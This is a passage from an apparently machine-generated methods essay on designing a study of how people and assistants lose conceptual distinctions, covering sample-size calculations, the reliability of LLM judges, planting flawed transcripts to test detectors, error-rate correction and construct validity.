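
Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196 cases, or about ten sessions of 20 cases. Detecting a difference between 90% and 85% would require about 680 cases.

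Losing one distinction would cause a drop of roughly ten points. If every participant completely lost one of the five distinctions and got only half of its four cases right, the average would fall from 90% to 82%.

Ten sessions would not really be enough, because answers from the same session are not independent. Someone who has lost the calibration distinction will probably miss several of the cases that depend on it. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per session and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same session.

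| Correlation (ρ) | Multiplier for 20 cases | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | 29 |
| 0.30 | 6.70 | 66 |

Giving each participant more cases is a poor substitute for running more sessions. With a correlation of 0.10, each group would need 20 sessions even if every participant judged an unlimited number of cases. A small pilot study could estimate the correlation.

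Comparing all three groups with each other also takes three tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. If the researchers divide the 5% significance level by three to correct for this, they need about 262 independent judgments per group. With a correlation of 0.10, that means 38 sessions per group, or 114 in total. Because each pair needs two people, the study would require 152 participants. The researchers should choose beforehand whose answers to count in each pair, since the two partners' answers will also be correlated.

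The study could estimate how much precision people lose on average, but it couldn't reliably flag one manager's session, and neither could the alarms for single conversations.

### Reminders, and distinctions nobody listed

A probe can remind a participant of the distinction it tests. Researchers can avoid this problem with the assistant by probing a forked copy of the conversation, but they can't do that with a person. Instead, they can mix the important cases with others about irrelevant differences and give no feedback. To find out when people lose a distinction, they can interrupt each person only once, at a random time, and combine the results across people.

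Giving the first test to only a random half of each group would help measure the reminder's effect. But with 38 sessions per group, this would compare 19 sessions with 19, so it could detect only a large effect. People who skip the first test also have no earlier answers, so they can contribute only to the comparison of final scores.

The experts' list may also be incomplete. In *Illusion of Alignment*, three models together found 87 different disagreements in the real meetings, but the best model found only 52.9% of them, which suggests how much a single observer can miss.

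If two experts make their lists separately, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many distinctions both have missed. Suppose one expert lists 12 distinctions, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The experts have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. But two experts with the same training may overlook the same distinctions, which would make the estimate too low.

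An open-ended question can find some of the differences that prepared questions miss. At the start and end of the session, participants could compare two cases and list every difference that matters to the decision. If many participants list a difference only at the start, the next study could test it directly. It would be weak evidence in the current study because, among many differences, some will be listed less often at the end by chance.

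### How far AI judges can be trusted

The experts would have to read a great many messages, so researchers will likely want to give some of the work to a language model. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of replies, the judges' choices matched people's 79% to 85% of the time. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

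Chance can't explain the whole gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. They put chance agreement at about one in three, and at that level 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their percentages leave out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so the judges probably had trouble recognizing ties. That would be a serious weakness in a search for erosion, where the right verdict on most pairs of sentences is that nothing important has changed.

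The same judges varied much more on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. Kappa was 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers switched off reasoning mode for several models, including GPT-5.4, which may have lowered their scores.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when it saw the same pair again, but it favoured replies in one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Agreement between judges can also mislead. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), scores from two small, older models correlated at 0.53 with each other but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the independence of judges' errors as a separate part of reliability. Adding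 another judge won't help if they all accept "reliable" as a fair summary for the same bad reason.

The task closest to judging erosion is probably the one in *RECITE* (2026), where GPT-4o, a much older model, rated whether two eligibility criteria were equivalent. On a scale from 0 to 4, its kappa with human experts was 0.69, within the experts' own range of 0.53 to 0.82 with each other. On a yes-or-no version, it was only 0.29. The first figure includes partial credit for near misses, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, it seems better to ask a judge how much a meaning has changed than whether it has changed.

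Clear criteria probably also help. *SecRespond* (2026) evaluates how AI agents respond to computer break-ins. Its AI judges and one security expert graded the same checkpoints with the same written criteria, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.94. No judge noticeably favoured models from its own family. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges preferred their own writing, and later work that linked this preference to how familiar the text was. Using a judge from a different company than the assistant's would therefore be sensible.

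In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) show what can happen when the criteria leave out the most important fault. Their company runs an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, and a model judges its test conversations on the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalization. The judge recorded a problem with the order's contents or confirmation in 114 of 220 conversations. It had no category for these problems and filed 113 of them under brand tone. The company's automatic quality check passed all 220 conversations because it never used the judge's scores. The "one in five" in the title is therefore mostly a result of how the company set up the system, rather than of what the judge could detect.

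A judge that looks for erosion should have a category for it. When it reports erosion, it should name the two things that the participants no longer distinguish, and quote both the last message that distinguished them and the decision that the change affects, so that a person can check the claim quickly. The quotations may be the least reliable part, since *JuICE* (2026) cites research that found only moderate agreement between models and people about which passages contain an error.

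### Planting erosion to test the detectors

Researchers can measure how much a judge misses by planting faults in the transcripts they give it. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind. Each item pairs two conversations about the same document, one of which has a single flaw in a single turn. The judge gets credit only if it names the flawed conversation, the turn and the type of flaw. One of the seven types resembles loss of conceptual precision, because a later turn contradicts an earlier correct claim by "shifting a qualifier or reframing".

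Tang and colleagues generated the two conversations separately, so a judge cannot find the flaw by looking for the one place where the wording differs. The sound conversation also gives the assistant an opportunity to make the same mistake. For example, if the flaw is an invented answer, the user in the sound conversation asks an equally unanswerable question, and the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The weaker of the 21 judges they tested tended to assign most flaws to one type. Asking the judges only to choose between two conversations would not have revealed this.

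A test for erosion would have to be longer, because erosion can develop over many turns. A writer could start with a conversation in which the participants separate accuracy from calibration, then write three continuations. In the first, the distinction disappears without comment and a later decision goes wrong. In the second, the participants announce that they are redefining "reliable". In the third, they simplify their language in a way that doesn't affect the decision. A good detector would flag only the first.

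People should check the planted transcripts before anyone uses them. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the invented meetings 2.77 out of 3 on average for how well they hid the disagreements, while two human annotators rated them 2.45. If models both write and approve the erosion, it may be easier to detect than their ratings suggest.

Once the researchers know a detector's error rates, they can correct its counts. Zhang and colleagues recommend a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

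true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Sensitivity* is the share of eroded sessions that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound sessions that it does not flag. If a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 14% of sessions, the estimated true rate of erosion is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 12%. If the detector flags nothing, as happened with the ordering company's quality check, the formula cannot recover the true rate.

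The correction assumes that the detector finds natural erosion as often as it finds the planted examples. If natural erosion is harder to notice and the detector finds only 40% of it, the same 14% would correspond to a true rate of about 26%. People should therefore also read a random sample of the sessions that the detector did not flag.

### Does the test measure conceptual precision?

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure, and tests of language models often provide little evidence of it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical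 tests to compare results. These shares are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that researchers usually report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself.

The contrast cases could fail in similar ways. A participant might get system B wrong because they are bad at percentages. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately, so the study should include a few questions that need the same arithmetic but not the distinction. Scores could also fall because participants are tired. To check, the researchers could add cases about a distinction unrelated to the problem. If scores on those fall just as far, the participants are probably tired.

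The scores should also predict something outside the test. To check this, the researchers can apply each participant's final review rule to the insurance system's answers and count the mistakes that would reach customers. If people who fail the calibration cases write rules as good as everyone else's, the cases are measuring something people don't need for this decision.
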